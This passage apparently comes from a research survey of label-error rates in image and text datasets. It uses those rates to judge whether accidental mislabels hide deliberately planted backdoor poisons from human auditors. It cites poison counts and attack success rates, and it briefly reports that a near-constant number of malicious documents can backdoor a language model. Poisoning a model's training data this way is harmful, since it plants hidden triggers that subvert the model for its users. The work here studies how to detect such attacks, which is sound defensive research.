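The error count also depends on which categories are included. Of ImageNet's 2,916 errors, 1,428 were correctable, 597 were multi-label, 293 were neither and 598 were non-agreement. Excluding the multi-label images, whose given labels are valid, leaves 2,319. Of CIFAR-10's 54 errors, 18 were correctable, 4 were neither, and the workers disagreed on the other 32. Disagreement was even more common for IMDB's film reviews, where 552 of the 725 errors were non-agreement and 173 were correctable.

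The workers sometimes chose a wrong correction. For one ImageNet photo labeled "tick", they accepted the suggestion "scorpion", but the photo showed a camel spider, which is neither. Such a mistake puts an image in the wrong category but does not change the number of errors, because "tick" was wrong anyway.

### Why the count is a lower bound

The workers saw only flagged items, so they could clear correct labels that the software had flagged by mistake but could not find wrong labels that it had missed. The final count treats every unflagged label as correct.

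Li and colleagues give a formula that makes the effect clear. Recall and precision here refer to all wrong labels, not just poisons:

$$\text{share flagged}=\text{true error rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

The share of examples flagged can be higher or lower than the true error rate, depending on whether false alarms outnumber missed errors. Once people have removed the false alarms, precision is close to 1 and the remaining share is the true rate multiplied by recall. This share can't exceed the true rate, and it is far lower if the method misses many errors.

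Northcutt and colleagues measured how many label errors confident learning had missed on ImageNet. For most classes, they took one flagged and one unflagged image at random, 1,934 images in all. The three of them and an experienced labeler reviewed these without knowing which were flagged. They looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds per image on average. At first they agreed on only 77% of the images, then discussed the rest until they reached a consensus.

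They judged 41% of the flagged images to be errors, almost the same share as the crowd workers had found in that sample. But 16% of the unflagged images were also errors. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, these add about 14 percentage points to the 6% that the workers had confirmed. This brings the total error rate to nearly 20%, and confident learning had flagged fewer than a third of those errors.

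Much of that 20% comes from the broad definition. Of the 160 errors among the unflagged images, only 32 were correctable, while 91 were multi-label and 37 were neither. If multi-label images count as correct, the same review implies an error rate of about 9%, close to the 11.1% that Guo calculates from the new labels by Volkov and colleagues.

The software's original estimate was also close to that figure. It flagged 5,440 images, or 10.9% of the validation set, though almost half of those flags were false alarms. The false alarms and missed errors roughly cancelled out, so the method can estimate the number of wrong labels fairly well even though it doesn't reliably identify which labels are wrong.

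## Measured error rates in image and text datasets

The error rates in the table below range from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 21% for a set of dialogue replies. Some datasets are cleaner than others, but the rates also differ because some researchers checked every item while others checked only suspicious ones, and because researchers defined errors differently.

Most of the figures below come from a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, who used confident learning to flag suspicious items and then showed them to crowd workers. Two newer projects relabeled ImageNet images from scratch. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports the lowest figure for ImageNet, with no annotator choosing the given label for 150 of 10,000 images. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had experts check the text labels that differed from those predicted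 by language models.

| Dataset | Source and year | Method | Counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, test | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-10, test | Guo, 2026 | About 50 votes on every image | Most common vote is for another class | 0.8% |
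| CIFAR-100, test | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256, all | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 1.54% |
| QuickDraw, all | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of a sample of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 10.12% |
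| ImageNet, 10,000 images | *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020 | Several annotators per image | No annotator chose the given label | 1.5% |
| ImageNet, validation | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 5.83% |
| ImageNet, validation, 625 classes | *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, 2026 | Relabeling of every image | Given label is not valid | 13.8% |
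| ImageNet, validation | Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | Relabeling of every image | Given label is not valid | 12.1% |
| AudioSet, test | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 1.35% |
| 20 Newsgroups, test | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 1.09% |
| IMDB, test | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 2.90% |
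| Amazon Reviews, all | Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd check of a sample of flagged items | No majority for the given label alone | 3.90% |
| PAWS (paraphrases), 160 items | Nahum and colleagues, 2024 | Expert check of labels that language models disputed | Experts rejected the given label | 6.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking), 160 items | Nahum and colleagues, 2024 | Expert check of labels that language models disputed | Experts rejected the given label | 8.1% |
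| MNBM (summaries), 160 items | Nahum and colleagues, 2024 | Expert check of labels that language models disputed | Experts rejected the given label | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue), 160 items | Nahum and colleagues, 2024 | Expert check of labels that language models disputed | Experts rejected the given label | 21.2% |

The ten rates from 2021 average 3.3%. They are lower bounds, but they include images with several valid labels and items the workers disagreed on. Without those two groups, the rate falls from 0.54% to 0.22% for CIFAR-10, from 5.85% to 3.55% for CIFAR-100, from 5.83% to 3.44% for ImageNet, and from 2.90% to 0.69% for IMDB.

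Northcutt and colleagues found fewer errors in simple or carefully checked datasets than in those with more automated labeling. The number of classes probably matters too. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 tiny images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and about ten times the error rate.

### The 2026 reannotation of ImageNet

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues released new labels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The researchers had trained the seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, in-house. None was hired as an expert on the classes, although some knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology.

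The original crowd workers saw a class definition and decided whether an image fitted it. The new annotators started from the images and then worked out what each class should mean:

1. The researchers sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes. A group had ten classes on average, so annotators didn't have to keep all 1,000 in mind.
2. Before labeling a group, the annotator looked through its images, read up on the classes and wrote a working definition of each. If a class name didn't fit the images, the team preferred to change the name and keep the images.
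3. The annotator then drew a box around each object that stood out at first glance and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. Software suggested boxes and showed the 20 classes it considered most likely, with example photos.
4. From time to time, the researchers secretly gave several annotators the same images and compared the results.
5. In a second round, annotators went back over finished images with the final guidelines and with suggestions from newer models. This round was still going on when the paper came out, but the researchers expected only minor changes.

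The team had expected to settle the labeling rules in advance but had to keep revising them as new problem cases appeared. At first, for example, annotators had to label every object they could find. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognizable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

The results divide the images into five groups:

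| New labels | Images | Share | Original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid class, same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% | Correct |
| Several valid classes, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% | Correct but incomplete |
| One valid class, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% | Wrong |
| Several valid classes, none of them the original | 1,387 | 2.8% | Wrong |
| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% | Wrong |

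The last three rows add up to 6,036 wrong labels, or about 12%. Only two thirds of these could be corrected to another of the 1,000 classes. The rest are on images that don't belong in the dataset.

A third of the images (33.3%) have several valid classes, which usually include the original label. Counting all of these images as errors would give a total error rate of about 43%. Earlier relabeling projects found several valid classes in only 11% to 22% of the images they covered. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their early rule of labeling everything. Their 33.3% figure may still be about right, since *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites a separate estimate of 30%, based on 1,000 images.

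Volkov and colleagues list several weaknesses. All the annotators had a European background and had to look up unfamiliar things, such as the abaya, a loose robe. A mistake in a class definition affects every image of that class. The software's suggestions may also have influenced the annotators, although some suggestions corrected real mistakes. In a test for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, annotators rechecked images for which the label from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from their new labels. In about half of these cases they adopted the model's label or added it to their own, so even careful relabeling had left errors.

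The 12% may be too low for wild animals, which the annotators were not trained to tell apart. The group's earlier project left out most wildlife and found 13.8% of labels wrong in the other 625 classes. If those results still hold, the rate in the remaining 375 classes would be only about 9%, which would be odd because those classes are the hardest to label. Ecologists who checked 13,450 validation images, mostly of wild animals, found 12% mislabeled overall and more than 90% in some classes, according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024).

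In an extreme example from *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) asked an expert to check four classes from the weasel family. The label was right for 68% of the photos labeled mink, 44% of those labeled weasel, 32% of those labeled polecat and 2% (one photo) of those labeled black-footed ferret. Most of the other photos in that last class showed pet ferrets, a different species with no class of its own in ImageNet.

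Other datasets have inherited ImageNet's problems. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many errors they contain by looking at images on which two very different models agreed. In ImageNetV2, a test set of 10,000 images built to replicate the original, the models' shared prediction differed from the dataset's label on 11.2% of these images. On ImageNet itself, the shared prediction differed from the new human labels on 4.7%, which roughly indicates how often both models make the same mistake. The difference implies at least 436 wrong labels in ImageNetV2, or 4.4% of the dataset. The same calculation gives at least 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings.

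### Why the ImageNet estimate doubled

The estimated error rate rose from 5.83% in 2021 to about 12% in 2026, although both studies examined the same labels from 2012. The estimates differ mainly because the crowd workers in 2021 reviewed only the 11% of images that software had flagged, while the annotators in 2026 reviewed all of them.

Northcutt and colleagues had already reviewed a random sample that indicated a total error rate near 20%, or about 9% excluding images with several valid labels. Most of the increase was therefore visible in 2021, but the 6% in the paper's abstract became better known.

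The change in definition makes the increase look smaller than it was. Without the incomplete labels and the disagreements, the 2021 figure is 3.44%, so the number of clearly wrong labels that people had found grew by a factor of about 3.5.

The remaining gap between the 9% implied by the 2021 sample and the 12% from 2026 is too large to be due to sampling error. A likely reason is that the new annotators had studied each class and could choose from all 1,000, while the 2021 reviewers mostly compared two labels. People who know more of the alternatives will probably reject more labels.

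The 1.5% from 2020 is so low because a label counted as wrong only if no annotator chose it, so one careless or generous annotator was enough to keep a wrong label from being counted. This method works well for finding the most obvious errors but poorly for counting all of them.

### How noisy new crowd labels are

The official CIFAR-10 labels went through several rounds of checking. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* introduces CIFAR-10N, a set of labels collected without that checking. Each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images was labeled by three workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned 3 cents for every ten images, plus a bonus if they did more than average. The researchers rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labeled each image, choosing first a broad group and then a class within it.

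| Labels | Share that differs from the official label |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% to 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, at least one of three workers wrong | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, one worker, 100 classes | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, one worker, 20 broad groups | 25.6% |

A single worker's labels on CIFAR-10 were wrong more than 20 times as often as the official ones seem to be. Taking the majority label from three workers halved the error rate but still left about 4,500 wrong labels. The 40.2% error rate for CIFAR-10N is from a version made deliberately bad by using a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which no ordinary labeling process would do.

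These figures treat the official labels as correct, which is a problem for CIFAR-100 in particular. Its photos of a man holding a flatfish are usually labeled "flatfish", so a worker's choice of "man" counts as an error. The true error rate for CIFAR-100N must be somewhat below 40%.

Pay and quality control probably make a big difference to error rates. For CIFAR-10H, Li and colleagues measured an error rate of only 5.1% for a single annotator. Even so, a company that buys one cheap label per image should expect far more errors than the well-known benchmarks contain. A label-only attacker is also most likely to have access to the labels in this situation.

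### Text datasets

The text datasets in the 2021 study have fairly low error rates, partly because their labels came from the people who wrote the texts or from where they posted them. Labels that require careful reading seem to be wrong much more often.

Nahum and colleagues studied four datasets whose labels indicate whether one text factually supports another. In one example, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the dataset wrongly labels the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported.

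Four language models labeled each pair of texts, using four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the answers. When the result differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers labeled the pair without seeing either answer, then discussed any disagreement. The models' answer differed from between 17.5% and 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. The two researchers agreed with the models' answer in 62% of these cases for BEGIN, but in only 28% for PAWS. When the models' confidence was above 95%, their answer was right over two thirds of the time.

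The rates are uncertain because each dataset's sample had only 160 items. Nahum and colleagues calculate that at least 15.8% of all labels in BEGIN are wrong, 11.6% in MNBM, 4.4% in VitaminC and 3.0% in PAWS. These minimums account only for sampling error. The study would also have missed any wrong label that matched the models' predictions, just as confident learning misses errors that its classifier repeats.

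More recent projects use language models in much the same way, but few report an error rate for ordinary classes. In *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from US court decisions, a GPT model flagged labels that differed from its own, and people reread those sentences in context. This removed nearly a fifth of the wrong labels. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabels posts for the writer's opinion on a topic. Its annotators first looked up the writer's other posts, since a single post may not show what the writer thinks.

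*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports the highest recent error rates, based on a check of 375 items from two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. About 42% of the items checked in each dataset contained an annotation error. But an annotator has many more chances to make a mistake when writing a logical formula than when picking a class, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary class labels are wrong.

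### What is known about training sets

Attackers put poisons into training data, but most of these studies checked test or validation data. The figures for QuickDraw, Amazon Reviews and Caltech-256 cover the whole dataset, including any data a developer might train on. For the others, the training set's error rate could be higher or lower.

Results from ImageNet's validation set may not carry over to its training set, because its makers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images. According to Kisel and colleagues, the training images labeled "canoe" are mostly canoes, with many kayaks among them, but the validation images with that label are all kayaks. Renaming the class "kayak" to fit the validation images would turn all the real canoes in the training set into label errors. Because the two sets can differ in this way, Volkov and colleagues make no claims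 about the training set.

No one has relabeled ImageNet's 1.2 million training images by hand, but there is some indirect evidence about their error rate. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, which can classify images without having learned from ImageNet's labels, on the training and validation images. It agreed with 86.1% of the training labels and 84.6% of the validation labels. If the training labels were much worse than the validation labels, the model should have agreed with them less often. The comparison is rough because the training images might also be easier to recognize.

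*Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) reports that software changed 8.6% of the training labels and removed another 3.7% of the images. The total of 12.3% is close to the 12% for the validation set, but this may be a coincidence. When Northcutt and colleagues checked flagged training images in 2019, 42% were false alarms, and the cleanup software must have missed some errors too.

Some training errors are easy to find. Kisel and colleagues found 5,836 training images that are exact copies of other training images, and almost all of these copies have conflicting labels. Sometimes both labels are valid, as with "laptop" and "notebook computer", but often at least one must be wrong. OpenCLIP also classified 24% of the training images labeled "tiger cat" as tigers, and the researchers think most of those images do show tigers.

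For CIFAR-10, the three new labels per training image allow a better estimate of the error rate. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images, choosing the official label on 59.79% and a different label on 0.48%, or about 240 images. Some of these 240 are probably errors in CIFAR-10, and others are images that all three workers mislabeled. Automated checks flagged fewer images, 0.3% with confident learning and 0.2% with Li and colleagues' method, but nobody checked whether those labels were wrong.

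For CIFAR-100, the two methods were further apart, at 4.6% and 1.0%, so neither is a reliable estimate of the error rate.

Training sets taken from the web with little checking are much noisier. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* lists estimated label error rates of 20% for Food-101N (310,000 food photos) and 38% for Clothing1M (a million pictures of clothes). Researchers got these figures by checking part of each dataset by hand.

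Natural label errors hide poisons much less effectively in experiments on CIFAR-10 than they would in a larger or less carefully checked dataset. Turner and colleagues planted 100 poisons in CIFAR-10's training set, which probably contains between 100 and 250 natural errors, so a mislabeled image found there would have a good chance of being a poison. The same proportion of poisons in ImageNet would be about 2,500 images. If 12% of ImageNet's training labels are wrong, there would be roughly 150,000 natural errors, or 60 for every poison.

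## Finding a few poisons among many errors by human review

Whether a reviewer can find an attacker's wrong labels among the accidental ones depends on how many there are of each, how many labels the reviewer checks and how often the reviewer is right. CIFAR-10 is a convenient example because so many attacks are tested on it. If the lower bound of 0.54% on the error rate of its test labels also holds for its 50,000 training labels, at least 270 of them are natural errors.

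### Poison counts and error counts

Turner and colleagues planted 100 poisons in their loss-ranking experiment, or 0.2% of the training images. Newer attacks can work with fewer. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted only 20 mislabeled images with triggers. When they picked the 20 at random, the attack success rate was 81% with a small patch as the trigger and 87% with a pattern blended over the whole image. They then sorted all images outside the target class into 20 groups of similar images and picked the most typical one from each. This raised the success rate to 98% with the patch and 96% with the blended pattern.

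Label-only attacks need many more poisons because no training image contains the trigger. Dey and Islam used FLIP to change 1,500 labels, or 3% of the total. The model then classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points.

The table shows what share of all wrong labels would come from the attacker if every poison counts as mislabeled. The last column is for a hypothetical dataset of the same size with the 12% error rate of ImageNet's validation set, or 6,000 natural errors.

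| Poisons | Share of the dataset | Share of wrong labels, 270 natural errors | Share of wrong labels, 6,000 natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.04% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 100 (Turner and colleagues) | 0.2% | 27% | 1.6% |
| 1,500 (FLIP) | 3% | 85% | 20% |

The argument from natural errors fits label-only poisons best, but in CIFAR-10 those would outnumber the natural errors by more than five to one. Natural errors outnumber label-only poisons only in the noisier dataset, by four to one. Natural errors easily outnumber 20 poisons with triggers, but a reviewer might notice the triggers. The 20 typical images that Yang and colleagues choose may also be the easiest to recognize as mislabeled, because a typical image clearly shows its true class.

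Larger datasets probably favor the attacker. A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, cited in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), found that the number of malicious documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. The number of natural errors does grow with the dataset. If 100 poisons were also enough for ImageNet, and 12% of its training labels are wrong, there would be about 1,500 natural errors for every poison.

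Using fewer poisons has a price, which Seddik and Seddik calculate for a very simple model. The attacker has to make the trigger stronger, and therefore usually easier to see. If $\pi$ is the share of poisons and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger, the attacker needs

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(fixed features)},\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(learned features)}$$

With a hundredth as many poisons, the trigger must be ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed in advance, but only about three times as strong if the model learns its features from the data, as modern networks do. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image datasets showed the same pattern. The formulas don't cover label-only attacks, which leave the training images unchanged.

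### What a random sample contains

The simplest audit is to check some labels at random. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, treat this as drawing items without putting any back. A sample of 1,000 from a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 poisons contains two of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

$$\frac{\binom{49{,}900}{1{,}000}}{\binom{50{,}000}{1{,}000}}\approx 0.98^{100}\approx 13\%$$

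Most audits are smaller than this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) examines 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Only 18% of those with human annotation reported an error rate. Among those that checked a sample, the median sample size was 200, and none of the publications justified it statistically. The survey recommends checking at least 500.

| Labels checked | No poison in the sample, 20 planted | No poison, 100 planted | No poison, 1,500 planted |
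|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92% | 67% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 82% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 13% | Almost 0% |

A reviewer can find a mislabeled image without recognizing it as a poison. On average, the sample of 1,000 contains five natural errors along with the two poisons. At an error rate of 12%, it would contain 120 natural errors, and two trucks labeled "deer" would hardly stand out among them.

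### Looking for a rise in the error rate

A reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of wrong label apart might still notice that there are too many. This is similar to acceptance sampling, a method that the US military first used to check deliveries of equipment and that Klie and colleagues propose for data annotation. The inspector checks $n$ items and rejects the whole batch if more than $c$ are faulty. Suppose the normal error rate is $p_0$, the poisons raise it to $p_1$, and $X$ is the number of wrong labels in the sample. The reviewer might look for values of $n$ and $c$ that satisfy

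$$P(X\le c\mid p_0)\ge 0.95,\qquad P(X\le c\mid p_1)\le 0.20$$

In other words, the audit should raise a false alarm on at most 5% of clean datasets and miss at most 20% of poisoned ones. For large samples, the number of labels to check is about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Adding 100 poisons to CIFAR-10 raises its error rate from 0.54% to 0.74%, and the formula gives a sample of about 9,300 labels to review. A sample of that size would contain around 50 wrong labels without the poisons and around 69 with them. The reviewer would suspect an attack after finding about 62 or more.

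| Poisons in 50,000 images | Rise in the error rate | Labels to check, starting from 0.54% | Labels to check, starting from 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 points | 213,000 | 4.1 million |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 9,300 | 164,000 |
| 1,500 | 3 points | About 120 | About 775 |

Three of these figures are larger than the dataset. At an error rate of 12%, the number of natural errors in 50,000 images would typically vary by about 73 in either direction by chance, so a hundred extra wrong labels wouldn't reliably stand out even if the reviewer checked every image.

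The formula is less suitable if the reviewer knows exactly how many errors the clean dataset had, for example from an earlier full review. Klie and colleagues point out that this kind of approximation is unreliable for samples larger than about a tenth of the data, and 9,300 is 19% of CIFAR-10's training set. Correcting for this reduces the 9,300 to about 7,800 and the 164,000 to about 38,000, which is still three quarters of the training set.

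Few reviewers know the normal error rate so precisely. The gap between the two estimates for CIFAR-10's test labels, 0.54% and 0.8%, is larger than the increase 100 poisons would cause. The gap is wider still for TACRED, a text dataset about relations between people, places and organizations. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, TACRED's makers checked 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%, but a later team checked everything and found 23.9%. A random sample of 300 would rarely be off by more than five points, so the two teams probably also had different standards for what counts as an error, although the survey presents the gap as a warning against small samples. An auditor who compares a new dataset with an older one could easily mistake stricter reviewing for an attack.

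Companies that buy labels may not be looking for small changes. Acceptance sampling checks whether a batch's error rate is within a set limit, and an attacker can stay within that limit. If a buyer accepted up to 5% wrong labels, CIFAR-10, with its 270 natural errors, could contain another 2,230, so all 1,500 of FLIP's changed labels would fit.

Reviewing each class separately works better, because most backdoor attacks have a single target class. If all 100 poisons are labeled "deer", the error rate in that class rises from 0.54% to about 2.5%. Testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, so each class needs a stricter threshold, but about 365 images per class are enough, or 3,700 in total instead of 9,300. At an error rate of 12%, the total falls from 164,000 to about 43,000, which is still most of the dataset. These figures assume that natural errors are equally common in every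 class. In practice some classes have many more than others, so a reviewer would need to know the normal rate for each.

### The trial with 48 professional labelers

So far we have assumed that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Zeng and colleagues tested how accurately people can pick out a clean set of images, which some defenses need. They recruited 48 experts from three data labeling companies.

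The researchers made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned each dataset with a different attack. They poisoned the same 100 images (10%) in every dataset so that the results would be comparable. Three people inspected each dataset, and nobody inspected more than one. The reviewers saw each image with its label on a web page and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

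| What the attack changed | Datasets | Reviewers | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8.33% |
| Label and image | 10 | 30 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | 15 | More than 86% |

Reviewers also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, which surprised Zeng and colleagues.

The reviewers caught 91.67% of the label-only poisons, which would equal 275 correct judgments out of 300 across three people. This suggests that people can spot a wrong label when they look for one. In the image-only attacks, where the labels still looked right, the reviewers did little better than someone flagging 10% of the images at random.

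A trigger in the image didn't seem to help reviewers find the poisons. The ten attacks that changed both label and image used corner patches, watermarks, reflections, slight warping and several kinds of noise. Reviewers missed slightly more of these poisons than of the label-only ones, probably because they relied mostly on the labels. Another possible reason is that some of the randomly chosen images already belonged to the target class and so kept a correct label.

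Zeng and colleagues conclude that people are better than the tested automated methods at finding changed labels but still aren't accurate enough. In the label-only dataset, about 1% of the images that reviewers passed as clean were poisons. That rate can be too high, since one method for removing backdoors failed when 8 of its 1,000 supposedly clean images were poisoned.

### Precision when poisons are rare

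The trial had far more poisons than most attackers would use, and precision depends heavily on their share. If $\pi$ is the share of poisons, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The next table uses the trial's results for label-only poisons, $r=0.9167$ and $f=0.0913$, and applies them to 50,000 images.

| Share of poisons | Poisons flagged | Other images flagged | Precision |
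|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the trial | 4,584 | 4,109 | 53% |
| 3%, as in FLIP | 1,375 | 4,428 | 24% |
| 0.2% | 92 | 4,556 | 2% |
| 0.04% | 18 | 4,563 | 0.4% |

If reviewers miss 10.8% of poisons, as they did for the attacks that also changed the image, precision at a 10% poison share is 52% instead of 53%. At a 0.2% share, precision is about 2% with either miss rate, so a reviewer would flag roughly 50 images for every poison caught.

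Most of those 50 are correctly labeled images that the reviewers doubted. If CIFAR-10 has 270 natural errors and reviewers catch them as often as the planted ones, natural errors make up only about 250 of the 4,556 other images flagged, and the remaining 4,300 or so have correct labels. In a dataset this clean, reviewers' mistakes do much more to hide the poisons than annotators' mistakes do.

A careful second look at the flagged images could remove most of these false alarms, leaving 92 poisons and about 250 natural errors. More than a quarter of the remaining images would then be poisons. In a dataset with 12% errors, the same procedure would leave 92 poisons and about 5,500 natural errors, so precision would still be below 2%. Natural errors do protect an attacker here, because a second look can't remove them.

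Having several people review each image would also help. If three reviewers made mistakes independently and the audit flagged only images that at least two of them doubted, recall would rise to 98% and the false positive rate would fall to 2.3%. At a 0.2% poison share, precision would be about 8%. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because the same blurry images tend to confuse everyone. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, a majority vote of three only halved the error rate of a single worker.

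False alarms are even worse for an audit that looks for a rise in the error rate. Reviewers like those in the trial would mark about 9.6% of CIFAR-10's labels as wrong before an attack and about 9.7% after someone added 100 poisons. Detecting that difference would take nearly 200,000 checks instead of 9,300, even if the auditor knew exactly how often the reviewers make mistakes.

Low precision matters less to someone willing to delete every flagged image. Doing so would remove about 9% of the dataset and leave only 8 of the 100 poisons, probably too few for the standard attack, which needed about 75 to work very well in Turner and colleagues' experiments. Checking every image in a dataset of this size also isn't that expensive. At the speed and pay of the crowd workers in the 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues (5 seconds per image and $7.20 an hour), one person could check all 50,000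 images in about 70 hours for $500. Professional labelers would cost more. For LAION-400M, the same calculation gives $4 million and over half a million hours.

### How far the trial applies to real audits

The reviewers in the trial were asked whether images were clean, so they knew that some might not be. Someone doing an ordinary quality check has no such warning. An earlier test in *WaNet* (2021) gave people even more help. Forty people learned how the attack worked, then saw 25 photos of traffic signs mixed with 25 poisoned copies. They answered wrongly at most 7.7% of the time for the older attacks in the comparison. But they were looking for altered images, not wrong labels, and half of the images were poisoned.

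In research on visual search, where people look for an object among others, observers may miss 10% of targets when these are common and 30% to 40% when they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before saying that they had found one, which usually also reduces false alarms. They didn't become measurably worse at telling targets from other objects. If the reviewers in the trial had missed 35% of the poisons instead of 8%, they would have found only 65 out of 100.

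Label audits may not have this problem to the same degree. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and label reviewers seldom get such feedback. People who sort items into categories one at a time without feedback can instead start to apply the rare category more generously. Deciding whether two photos show the same face seems closer to a label audit, and in one study of this task, people missed more of the rare mismatches only when they received feedback. Few visual search experiments have used targets rarer than 1%, so a 0.2% share of poisons is outside the range that researchers know well.

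An auditor could add some known wrong labels to the data to keep reviewers alert, much as airport security projects fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. These labels would also show how many errors each reviewer misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Fifty of the students also saw 50 extra displays mixed in with the rest, all containing a T, and got feedback on those. The other 52 saw their 50 extra displays in a single block, also with feedback, and only half of these contained a T. Both groups found more of the rare targets than they did without the extra displays. But Becker and colleagues found that the extra displays helped mainly with targets of the same kind. Adding trucks labeled "deer" might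 therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a dog labeled "cat", and the auditor doesn't know which mistakes the attacker has chosen.

The small images probably made the trial harder. Many CIFAR-10 photos are hard to recognize at 32 by 32 pixels, which may explain much of the 9.13% false positive rate. Crowd workers who labeled the same kind of image from scratch disagreed with the official label about 18% of the time. Reviewers might raise fewer false alarms with larger photos of everyday objects, but perhaps not with larger photos of snakes or weasels. Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 and left the effects of image size and subject to future work.

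The figure of 91.67% also comes from only three people and a single set of 100 poisons, each with a random wrong label. It may not hold for an attack that turns one particular class into another. The researchers considered it unnecessary to test such an attack, reasoning that a person judges each image separately and would find both kinds equally hard. But a random wrong label for a cat is "dog" only one time in nine, and the alternatives include "airplane", "ship" and "truck", which are easy to spot. An attacker who changed only cats to dogs would give the reviewer none of these easy cases.

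## Whether deliberate mislabels resemble natural ones

The argument from natural errors also assumes that deliberate mislabels resemble accidental ones, individually and as a group. Whether they do depends first on which mistakes annotators usually make.

### Which classes people confuse

The crowd labels that *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* collected for CIFAR-10's training images contain thousands of honest mistakes. Workers swapped "truck" and "automobile" in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than any other two classes. They usually mislabeled animals as other animals. The remaining mistakes were rare and spread fairly evenly over the other classes.

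CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern with more classes. Workers mistook most classes for fewer than four others, and they swapped the labels of about 20% of the snake and worm images. For shrews, pine trees and streetcars, the most common label was wrong.

Workers also preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer", so "deer" was one of the least used labels in CIFAR-10. A surplus of wrong "deer" labels would therefore be more unusual than a surplus of wrong "automobile" labels.

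These mistakes come from workers' uncorrected answers. The errors in the official labels remained after several rounds of checking and may follow a different pattern, though the known example of a frog labeled "cat" fits the workers' pattern.

Natural errors also tend to occur in unclear images, whereas the standard attack uses randomly chosen images and the attack by Yang and colleagues uses the most typical ones.

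### Which wrong labels attackers use

Suppose an attacker picks 100 CIFAR-10 images at random, adds a trigger to each and labels them all "deer". On average, 10 are already deer, 50 show other animals and 40 show vehicles. A reviewer could take some of the 50 animal labels for honest mistakes, especially those on horses. But people rarely label a vehicle as a deer, and natural label errors would not contain the trigger.

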